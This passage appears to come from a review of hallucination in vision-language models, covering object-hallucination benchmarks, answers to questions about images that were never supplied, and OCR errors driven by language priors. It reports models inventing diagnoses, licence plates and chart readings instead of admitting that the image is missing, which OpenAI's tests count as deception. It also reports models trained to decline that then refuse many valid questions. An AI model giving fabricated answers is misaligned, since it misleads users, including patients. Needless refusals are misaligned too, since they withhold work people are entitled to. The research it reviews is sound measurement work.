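With the method, InstructBLIP answered "yes" to fewer questions about absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL answered "yes" to more of them, and their accuracy rose only because they also recognised more of the objects that were present. For these two models, the method increased the error it was meant to reduce, at least on this set. Some of the new "false" answers may be label errors, since almost a tenth of the adversarial "no" questions are mislabelled or ambiguous.

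The comparison also favors the method because the baseline sampled words at random. Discarding unlikely words, as the fourth step does, would improve such sampling even without the noisy copy. Jana and colleagues' CHAIR results suggest that the choice of baseline matters. With sampling, 56.6% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object, compared with 49.2% with contrastive decoding and 47.8% when the model always chose the most likely word, without contrast. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the corresponding figures were 49.4%, 47.6% and 46.6%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) also disputes that contrastive decoding reduces object hallucination.

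Contrastive decoding's main drawback is that it runs the model twice for every word. Leng and colleagues call the overhead minimal, but only in comparison with methods that need more training or additional models. Jana and colleagues report that their method, which avoids the second run, keeps 80% of normal speed and is 1.3 times as fast as the average of its competitors, which include contrastive decoding. The competitors therefore average roughly 60% of normal speed.

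### Newer models and tests

Recent open models invent fewer objects. Zohrabi and colleagues asked several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to describe 500 COCO photos in detail, always choosing the likeliest word:

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 15.2% | 75.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 8.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 8.0% | 74.6% |

A quarter of Qwen3-VL's detailed descriptions still named at least one object that was apparently not in the photo. F1 here combines the share of a caption's objects that are really in the photo with the share of the photo's objects that the caption names. It hardly changed, although the newer models named absent objects much less often. This implies that they also left out more of what was in the photos, so some of their improvement may come from naming fewer objects.

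CHAIR and POPE don't show whether a model mentions a nonexistent fork because it processed the image poorly or because tables usually have forks. RePOPE corrects POPE's labels but doesn't separate these causes. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate them by changing the image and the text independently. They used an image generator to make 124 scenes, each containing an unexpected object, and then edited each scene to remove an object one would expect to find there.

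Researchers test vision by cropping the image closer to the unexpected object while keeping the question the same. If the model now detects an object it had missed, the full picture was too cluttered or the object too small. They test the influence of text by keeping the image the same and putting a false claim before the question. The claim becomes increasingly confident, from "I suspect there is no..." to "I am certain there is no...". A matching series of claims tests whether the model accepts that a missing object is present.

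They use the answers to calculate two scores out of 100. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the percentage of present objects that the model misses in the cropped images. PriorRobust measures how rarely the model gives wrong answers across the neutral question and the three levels of pressure.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 89.1 | 36.7 |
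| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (closed) | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InternVL2.5-2B and GPT-5.2 have similar scores for perception, but misleading text causes errors in the smaller model far more often. An ordinary test would have shown this only as lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues also say that larger models are better at recovering objects from cropped images, but in their table Qwen2.5-VL scored lower on PerceptionAbility with 72 billion parameters than with 3 billion.

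Another experiment varied the crop and the pressure together on four sizes of InternVL2.5. Closer crops reduced missed objects at every level of pressure, and more pressure increased them at every crop, which fits the odds rule. A smaller test based on 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

PerceptionAbility shares a weakness with POPE. PerceptionAbility counts only missed objects, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100. InstructBLIP-7B scored 89.1 but answered only 28.6% of all the questions correctly.

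PriorRobust mostly measures whether a model accepts a false statement in the prompt, rather than whether it has learned that some objects, such as forks and knives, usually appear together. The neutral question about an expected but missing object is a better test of learned co-occurrence, since nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards "yes". However, PriorRobust merges the answers to this question with answers to prompts that do push the model towards "yes".

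## Answers about images that were never supplied

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford reported that leading vision-language models, when asked about a photo that was never supplied, usually answer anyway instead of pointing out that it is missing. They call such an answer a mirage, to distinguish it from a false detail added to a description of a real picture. With no image, the answer depends entirely on the model's language prior.

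### Phantom-0

The Stanford team wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include brain scans, birds, handwriting and satellite pictures. A typical question is "What is the license plate number shown?", and no question comes with an image. The researchers sent the questions through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that programs use to reach a model. They gave no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon.

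GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. The average rate across the categories was above 60% for all the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

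Small additions to the prompt made mirages more common. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through the APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference. Software that announces an attachment but fails to send it would therefore be especially likely to cause mirages.

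The judge may have overstated the rates. It checked only for an admission or a sign of doubt, so it would also count a refusal on other grounds as a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model the same judging instructions and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. The smaller model caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. Those responses were about blank or wrong images, and the smaller model also counts an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. That mistake can't occur in Phantom-0, so its rates are probably less inflated.

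### Invented scans and a lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing (ECG), a pathology slide and a photo of a mole, without supplying any of them. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices of words. Repeating a request without an image samples the model's language prior directly.

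"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual results, but diseases as a group were much more common. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people collect and publish images because something noteworthy is visible in them, so a model would predict that an image accompanying a medical question shows disease. The prompt may also have contributed. It stated that one image was attached and asked "what is your final diagnosis?" Like the wording in the Aachen study of GPT-4V, this question implies that there is something to diagnose. A comparison with a neutral prompt would have shown how much the wording mattered.

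The result also comes from only one model. In Phantom-0, when asked about a chest X-ray that was never supplied, GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a healthy chest, which can be as dangerous as wrongly reporting a heart attack.

### Test scores without the images

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests, with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score:

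mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' averages were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

These figures overstate how informative the text is, because the mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, a mirage score of 71%. Guessing at random without the images would get 20% right, which would give a score of 33%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score to 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology test on which the team used yes-or-no questions. If a model gets 75% right with the images, guessing at random without them would give it a score of 67%. This may explain part of the high scores on medical tests.

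Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added, but counts later in the paper contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points to 68.8%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam, it scored 37.9% without images and 39.9 points higher with them.

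Researchers trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On a held-out part of the test, the model outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

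This result shows that a model can pass the test without looking at an X-ray, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read one. The result doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is also unfair, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to go with which wording.

Tests vary widely in how many of their questions can be answered from the text alone. Ahmed and colleagues used questions from ten areas, including pathology, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Supplying the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the area.

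Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, replaced each image with one from another question instead of removing it. They argue that missing or blank images are unlike anything in a model's training and can cause unpredictable behaviour. On 23 tests, they took a majority vote of three open models and found that only four tests required both the image and the question. One of these was POPE, which asks about present and absent objects in the same photo, so neither the photo nor the question alone gives away the answer. On many other tests, the models could often pick the right option from the image and the list of options even when the question was unrelated, a shortcut that removing the image can't detect.

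### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Test designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without saying so. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess and its reasons. The model was less accurate in this condition on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

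The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the model more conservative, so it relies on obvious clues in the question. Without the instruction, the model describes an imaginary picture that fits one of the options, drawing on less obvious patterns from its training. Another of their experiments fits this idea: naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two tests they tried, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those tests.

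The evidence is fairly strong that a designer who relies on the guessing instruction will miss some questions that models can answer without the image. The evidence for two separate modes of reasoning is weaker, because the added text announced the missing image, asked for a guess and asked for written reasons all at once. The researchers tried this on one model with one wording and acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

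*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for a mechanism inside the models. The researchers label a response as mirage-like by comparing the model's answers with and without the image, and test whether the model's internal numbers predict the label. The two sources of mirages they propose, false internal images and biases in the text, resemble Asadi and colleagues' two modes. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that the study didn't intervene on either source. Successful prediction shows that the internal numbers carry information about mirages, but it doesn't show that they cause mirages.

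### Testing the B-Clean filter

If models can answer many questions without the image, one remedy is to throw those questions away. Asadi and colleagues' filter, B-Clean, works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the test without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

The researchers skipped an optional step that trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove. They applied the filter to three tests with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The first column of figures below comes from their paper, and the other two are calculations for comparison.

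| Test | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from three random guessers | Expected if the models' correct answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5 options) | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong 80% of the time. Three independent guessers all get it wrong 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the filter would remove 48.8% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. A large share of the questions B-Clean removes may therefore be ones that a model answered correctly by luck.

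The last column uses each model's measured accuracy without images and assumes that the models' results on a question are independent. If the wording gave away the answers to particular questions, the models should tend to get the same questions right, and the filter would remove fewer questions than the column shows. Their correct answers did overlap on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, but hardly at all on MicroVQA. One explanation is that the text of a typical MicroVQA question lets a model rule out two or three options and guess among the rest. Many of the removed questions would then still need the image.

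The filter also changes what the remaining questions measure. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, less than the 20% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 23.2%. GPT-5.1 fell short of chance by only 11 questions (37 correct instead of 48), which luck could just about explain, but a selection effect would produce the same result. B-Clean keeps a question only if all three models get it wrong without the image, often because the wording makes a wrong option attractive, and that option stays attractive when the image is restored. Any of the three models would score 0% if it ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers. Questions with a wrong official answer are also likely to survive the filter, because a good model would miss them with or without the image.

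About four-fifths of GPT-5.1's measured benefit from the images came from questions that B-Clean removes as unsuitable for measuring it. With images, the model answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly, including about 604 of the 802 that B-Clean removed. Without images, it had answered 456 of those 802 correctly. The images therefore added about 148 correct answers among the removed questions and about 37 among the rest.

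Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering. They stress that rankings changed on two of the three tests. On both, however, only second and third place swapped, and they ended 1.1 and 2.0 points apart on about 500 questions or fewer. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests.

They also recommend measuring the difference between accuracy with and without images, which seems better. If researchers asked each question several times in both conditions, they could keep them all, and lucky guesses would tend to cancel out.

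### OpenAI's test with missing charts

An earlier result in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) seems to conflict with Phantom-0. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and classified a response as deceptive if it attempted an answer as if the chart were there. The deception rate was 87% for OpenAI's older model o3 and 9% for GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

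Training probably explains much of the difference between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. For some tasks, OpenAI removed important content from the request, and its example of the problem is a question about an unavailable image. The chart test closely resembles this training.

Differences between Phantom-0 and OpenAI's test could explain GPT-5's much higher rate on Phantom-0. Phantom-0's questions cover 20 kinds of image and come with almost no instructions. Its judge counts any response that contains neither an admission that the image is missing nor a sign of doubt, whereas OpenAI used its own classifier. The Stanford team also tested some GPT models with reasoning switched off, while OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version. Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance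 is unknown.

Later models did worse on the chart test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December, gives two rates for each model:

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict rule is an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to say that the chart is missing. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put the instruction ahead of admitting the problem. This accounts for only part of the rise, because GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Strict rules also made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so they don't force a model to invent an answer. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, because the earlier card doesn't separate strict from lenient rules.

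Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can therefore become more honest on average while getting much worse when an image is missing. Something similar may have happened with text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when information might be missing.

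### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes mirages likely. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the right answer. If a model ignores the images but otherwise predicts as well as possible, its average penalty exceeds the minimum by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is uncertainty about the answer A. The first term is the uncertainty given the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty given both Q and the image V. Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" 90% of the time and the image always determines it. The difference is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less a model loses by ignoring the images. Ordinary training also contains no examples with a missing or wrong image, so it never rewards a model for declining to answer.

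The researchers added such examples. They showed each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. An earlier stage trained the connector to match questions with the right images. They applied the method to ten open models, repeating it for some, for a total of 15 runs. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

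However, the trained models also decline more questions about valid images. Over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share they failed to answer rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. In the worst run, with InternVL3-8B, it reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show which examples matter. The first three columns of figures give mirage rates:

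| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

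Training only on questions with the right images made mirages nearly universal, while raising accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans could cause the same problem and notice only the higher accuracy. Training on examples with blank images taught the model only to recognise blank images, and training it to decline unanswerable questions helped little. If commercial models generalise as narrowly, this would help explain why GPT-5 did so well on a test that resembled its training but so badly on Phantom-0.

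The experiments also reproduced the effect of strict output rules. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The same instruction raised the rate of a model trained with both stages only slightly, from 13.9% to 15.6%. Training can therefore make a model report a problem even when the requested format discourages it.

These results support the argument about missing examples more than they support the rest of the theory. The connector stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%, and it used a different formula from the one in the researchers' proof. The blank and wrong images in the new questions were made in the same way as those used in training, but the rate still fell from 38.0% to 5.2% on MMStar, a separately prepared test.

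Another option is to add a separate program that blocks unsupported answers, without changing the model. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models and reduced the rate to 7.5% with a program that checks how well the image matches the question. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar filter could stop about as many mirages as their training did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but with the filter the model answered 38.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the trained model. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-diagnosis system from their own group produced no mirages, because it compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image.

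### Models from late 2026

Larger models seem to produce fewer mirages. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the mirage rate for untrained Qwen2.5-VL models was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. However, these models are now old.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images, after removing or revising questions that the text alone could answer. It tested 28 models, including several from late 2026, with and without the images. With the images, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%, and the weakest model scored 16.3%.

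Accuracy without the images doesn't show whether a model's responses mention that they are missing. Han and colleagues mark a response without a final answer as wrong, so a response that only says the image isn't visible gets the same score as one that describes a made-up spectrum and picks the wrong option. They therefore separately counted the responses that mentioned a missing image, but caution that their prompt asks for an answer and doesn't invite the model to abstain.

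## Reading text in images when the words are unlikely

Vision-language models now transcribe ordinary documents with few mistakes. Developers commonly measure this with OmniDocBench, whose current version, 1.6, has 1,651 pages. The overall score is the average of three scores out of 100, for text, formulas and tables (*OvisOCR2 Technical Report*, 2026). The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 96.74 for Alibaba's OvisOCR3, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, and the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists two other small systems at 96.83 and 96.87. These are the developers' own figures.

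Models score lower on messier pages. *FinixDoc* (2026) says the previous version of OmniDocBench mainly tested clean, digitally created pages. On Wild-OmniDocBench, which uses photographed pages, Xiaomi lists GLM-OCR at 85.08 and HunyuanOCR-1.5 at 77.62. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) reports a higher score, 93.19, on a different test of real-world conditions.

All these pages contain real text, which is predictable. If a smudge covers part of "payable within 30 days", a model can get the phrase right from the visible letters or from its language prior, and the score is the same either way. Experiments with nonsense words and unreadable characters can partly separate these two sources.

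### One wrong digit

The usual measure of transcription is the character error rate (CER):

CER = (wrong + missing + extra characters) ÷ characters in the correct text

Suppose an invoice lists 2,000 steel brackets at €14.69 each. The page has 1,200 characters, and a smudge covers part of the price. Two systems transcribe everything else perfectly. (The example is invented.)

| | Printed | System A | System B |
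|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | €14.69 | €14.99 | €I4.G? |
| Wrong characters | | 1 | 3 |
| CER | | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| Cost of 2,000 brackets | €29,380 | €29,980 | none, because "I4.G?" is not a number |

System A has the lower error rate but does more harm. Accounting software would reject System B's price, and a clerk would notice it at a glance. System A's price looks normal, so the buyer may overpay by €600. To catch the mistake, someone has to look at the original or check the multiplication against the printed total. A language prior makes this kind of error more likely because it favours text that looks right.

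With a character error rate (CER) of 0.1% and errors spread evenly, about 0.6% of invoices would have a wrong digit in a six-digit total, or 600 in every 100,000. But the average doesn't show whether the errors are in the totals or in the small print.

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose scoring errors by their consequences. Their software calculates an ordinary score for how much of the page a system recovered, and a cap that falls with each serious error. The final score is the lower of the two. They designed it so that reading 1,250 as 1,350 takes at least ten points off the score, however long the page is, while leaving out the comma takes off none. The best document-reading system scores 90.1 and the best general vision model 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells document-reading software, and they set the severity levels using their own judgement.

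### How DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR in October 2025, partly to test whether a picture of text can take up less room in a language model than the text itself. A language model's computation grows with the square of the length of its input, so a compact picture could make long documents cheaper to process. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, describe the steps:

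1. The software resizes or pads the page to a square. In "Base" mode the square is 1,024 pixels wide.
2. It cuts the square into patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 4,096 patches.
3. A small network processes the patches, mostly within local windows.
4. A compressor reduces every 16 patches to one visual token, leaving 256.
5. A larger network passes information between all the visual tokens.
6. A language model writes out the text.

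"Small" mode uses a 640-pixel square and 100 visual tokens, and "Tiny" mode uses a 512-pixel square and 64. In Tiny mode, a page with 1,000 text tokens (words or word fragments) has about 16 text tokens for every visual token. Where the smaller picture or the merging loses the fine differences between letters, what the model writes depends largely on its language prior.

Wei and colleagues report about 97% precision when a page has fewer than ten text tokens per visual token, and about 60% at twenty, though the second figure comes from only four pages. They suggest that precision falls on long pages because the layouts are more complex or because the letters blur in the small image. Neither explanation shows how much of the correct text came from the language model's expectations.

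### Removing the meaning

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tried to find out by making the text harder to predict. They took the text of 112 English pages from a test set called Fox and rendered it as new images, so that ordinary and altered pages had the same typography. They altered the text in several ways:

- **Absurd words:** they replaced important words with odd ones of similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly".
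- **Damaged words:** they swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in 5% or 10% of the words.
- **Random letters:** they replaced every word with two to ten random letters in mixed upper and lower case.

| Mode | Visual tokens | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Small | 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

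The paper's main result, a fall from about 90% to 20%, applies only to Tiny mode. The fall was smaller with more visual tokens, and in Base mode absurd words made almost no difference. The modes also differ in resolution, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of image sharpness.

Some of the errors look like autocorrection. The model changed "ayreadl" to "already", "eepetadr" to "expected" and "Squeaker" to "Square". Swapping letters in 10% of the words lowered precision by 9.9 points in Tiny mode and 4.2 in Base mode. If precision counts whole words, the drop in Tiny mode is about what it would be if the model got every altered word wrong, while in Base mode the model must have copied more than half of them correctly.

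Liang and colleagues conclude from the random-letter result that most of the accuracy in compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition", but the test may understate how many letters the model recognised, because a word counts as wrong if a single letter is wrong. A model that gets 76% of letters right would get only about 19% of six-letter words right (0.76⁶), so the model may have recognised around three letters in four. The example in the paper is consistent with this, since the model read "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", which is wrong as a word but has most of the letters. Case is also harder to judge in random strings, because capital and small versions of letters such as "c" and "s" differ mainly in size, and real words usually make the case obvious.

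Random letters are also harder to compress. A letter chosen at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case letters carries log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits, far more than a letter in an English sentence, which is partly predictable from its neighbours. The vision encoder was trained mostly on pages of real text and may have learned to represent common letter patterns compactly. Some of the fall could therefore come from encoder errors rather than from the language model overriding the encoder's output. The autocorrected words are better evidence of overriding, but the encoder may have encoded a blurred "ayreadl" as "already".

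### Pipelines and end-to-end models

A traditional OCR pipeline uses separate programs to find the lines of text, recognise the characters in each line and, in some cases, reconstruct tables or the reading order. An end-to-end model produces the text of the whole page directly.

Liang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-OCR with other systems on ordinary text and random letters. They count 13 systems, but two of these are DeepSeek-OCR's own modes, so there are 11 others. The table shows a selection:

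| System | Ordinary text | Random letters | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68.2 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (pipeline) | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |
| MinerU (pipeline) | 8.9% | 3.7% | 5.3 |

PaddleOCR-v5 was easily the most robust, although most of the end-to-end models did better on ordinary text. MinerU failed on both kinds of text because it treated each page as a single block of text. The finding that pipelines are more robust therefore depends on one working system. MonkeyOCR provides some indirect support, because Wei and colleagues class its smaller version as a pipeline, while Liang and colleagues call it end-to-end.

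The comparison also shows that compression isn't the only problem. In Wei and colleagues' tests on OmniDocBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used an average of 3,949 visual tokens per page, about fifteen times as many as DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode. Yet it scored 46.9% on random letters, against 61.7% for Base mode.

Today's pipelines often use a vision-language model to read each region, so they can have a strong language prior too. Dividing the page still seems to help with ordinary documents. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) reports 91.57 on OmniDocBench when its model reads whole pages, and 95.52 when another program identifies the layout first.

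### Long text in a single image

Liang and colleagues tested how much text DeepSeek-OCR could read from a single image. They had GPT-5.1 write five stories, repeated each until it reached about 20,000 text tokens, and rendered increasingly long extracts as single images. Precision fell to zero by 8,500 text tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes, and by 10,500 in Small mode.

The output became useless well before that. In one Base-mode example, the model transcribed the opening of a 2,500-token extract almost perfectly, changing only a name and a few details. At 3,000 tokens it began with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet, and at 4,000 it repeated phrases about a narrow hallway. The change came between about 10 and 12 text tokens per visual token, close to the limit Wei and colleagues had reported.

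The researchers attribute the final collapse to the limited information a fixed grid of visual tokens can hold. That doesn't explain why Large mode, with 400 tokens, failed at the same length as Tiny mode, with 64. Another possible cause is that DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the longer outputs were longer than those it was trained on. Small mode's result doesn't fit either explanation well. The letters also became too small to read. At four characters per text token, an extract of 8,500 tokens leaves fewer than 8 pixels for each character in Tiny mode.

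The collapse applies to a single image, but a long document can be split across many. This experiment didn't include DeepSeek-OCR's mode for cutting large pages into tiles. On newspaper pages with 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens, Wei and colleagues found that tiling reduced edit distance, a measure similar to CER, from 0.645 in Base mode to 0.122.

### From nonsense to real documents

In most documents, the words around a smudge are good evidence of what it covers, and a system that ignored them would make more mistakes. Liang and colleagues' test measures how a system behaves without that help. Real pages lack it only in places, such as serial numbers, unusual surnames and drug codes. The researchers didn't test tables, formulas or computer code, where such hard-to-predict strings are common.

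*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares five vision-language models, including DeepSeek-OCR, with two traditional programs, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic, using both real scans and altered text. On the real scans, neither type of system was consistently better. Kraken, trained on similar books, had a median character error rate (CER) of 4.1% in Greek and 3.1% in Arabic. Tesseract, trained on other material, had 7.5% in Greek and 24.6% in Arabic. The vision-language models ranged from 4.1% to 8.0% in Greek and from 10.5% to 20.8% in Arabic.

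The strongest scrambling of characters raised the median character error rate of the vision-language models by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 6.1 for the traditional programs. Changing the word order had little effect on either group. The vision-language models therefore seem to rely much more on familiar spellings than on sensible sentences.

Even so, a plausible wrong word doesn't prove that a model didn't use the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the image. The image contributed less to olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions than to its ordinary letter confusions, while the opposite was true for Qwen3-VL-8B.

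They also had a language model correct the transcriptions without seeing the pages, which in effect strengthens the language prior. This significantly improved four of seven systems in Greek but made six of seven worse in Arabic. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model trained to regain its language skills. After this training, the model read one more of 50 samples of stylised lettering, a negligible gain, but seven fewer of 50 strings that weren't words.

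For many writing systems, even ordinary text is unfamiliar to the models. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 100 scripts and found that most did well on fewer than ten. On unfamiliar scripts, models produced random noise or characters from similar scripts that were familiar.

### Signs with meaningless words

Scrambled pages are artificial, but signs, number plates and product labels often contain text that isn't a word. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and another from "PULL" to "PULLa". Models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". The models only had to read the signs, unlike in tests where a written label makes a model misidentify the object shown.

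The researchers then collected 1,730 examples from existing photo collections, choosing isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 45.3, and two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Mini-Monkey, did slightly better, with 48.3 and 46.5. People scored 96.8. All three models are old by 2026. Many of the photos also had low contrast or partly hidden text, so the low scores aren't entirely due to meaningless words.

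To find where the errors arose, Liu and colleagues looked at the first wrong token in each answer and calculated how strongly every layer of the language model favoured it:

hallucination score = P(wrong token) ÷ (P(wrong token) + P(correct token))

In an invented example, a layer that gives "MO" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "MM" 0.2 has a score of 0.75, or odds of 3:1 for the wrong answer. The researchers also measured how much of each layer's attention within the image went to the area containing the text. Layers that gave this area more attention tended to favour the wrong token less. Some middle layers favoured the correct reading even though the model's final answer was wrong.

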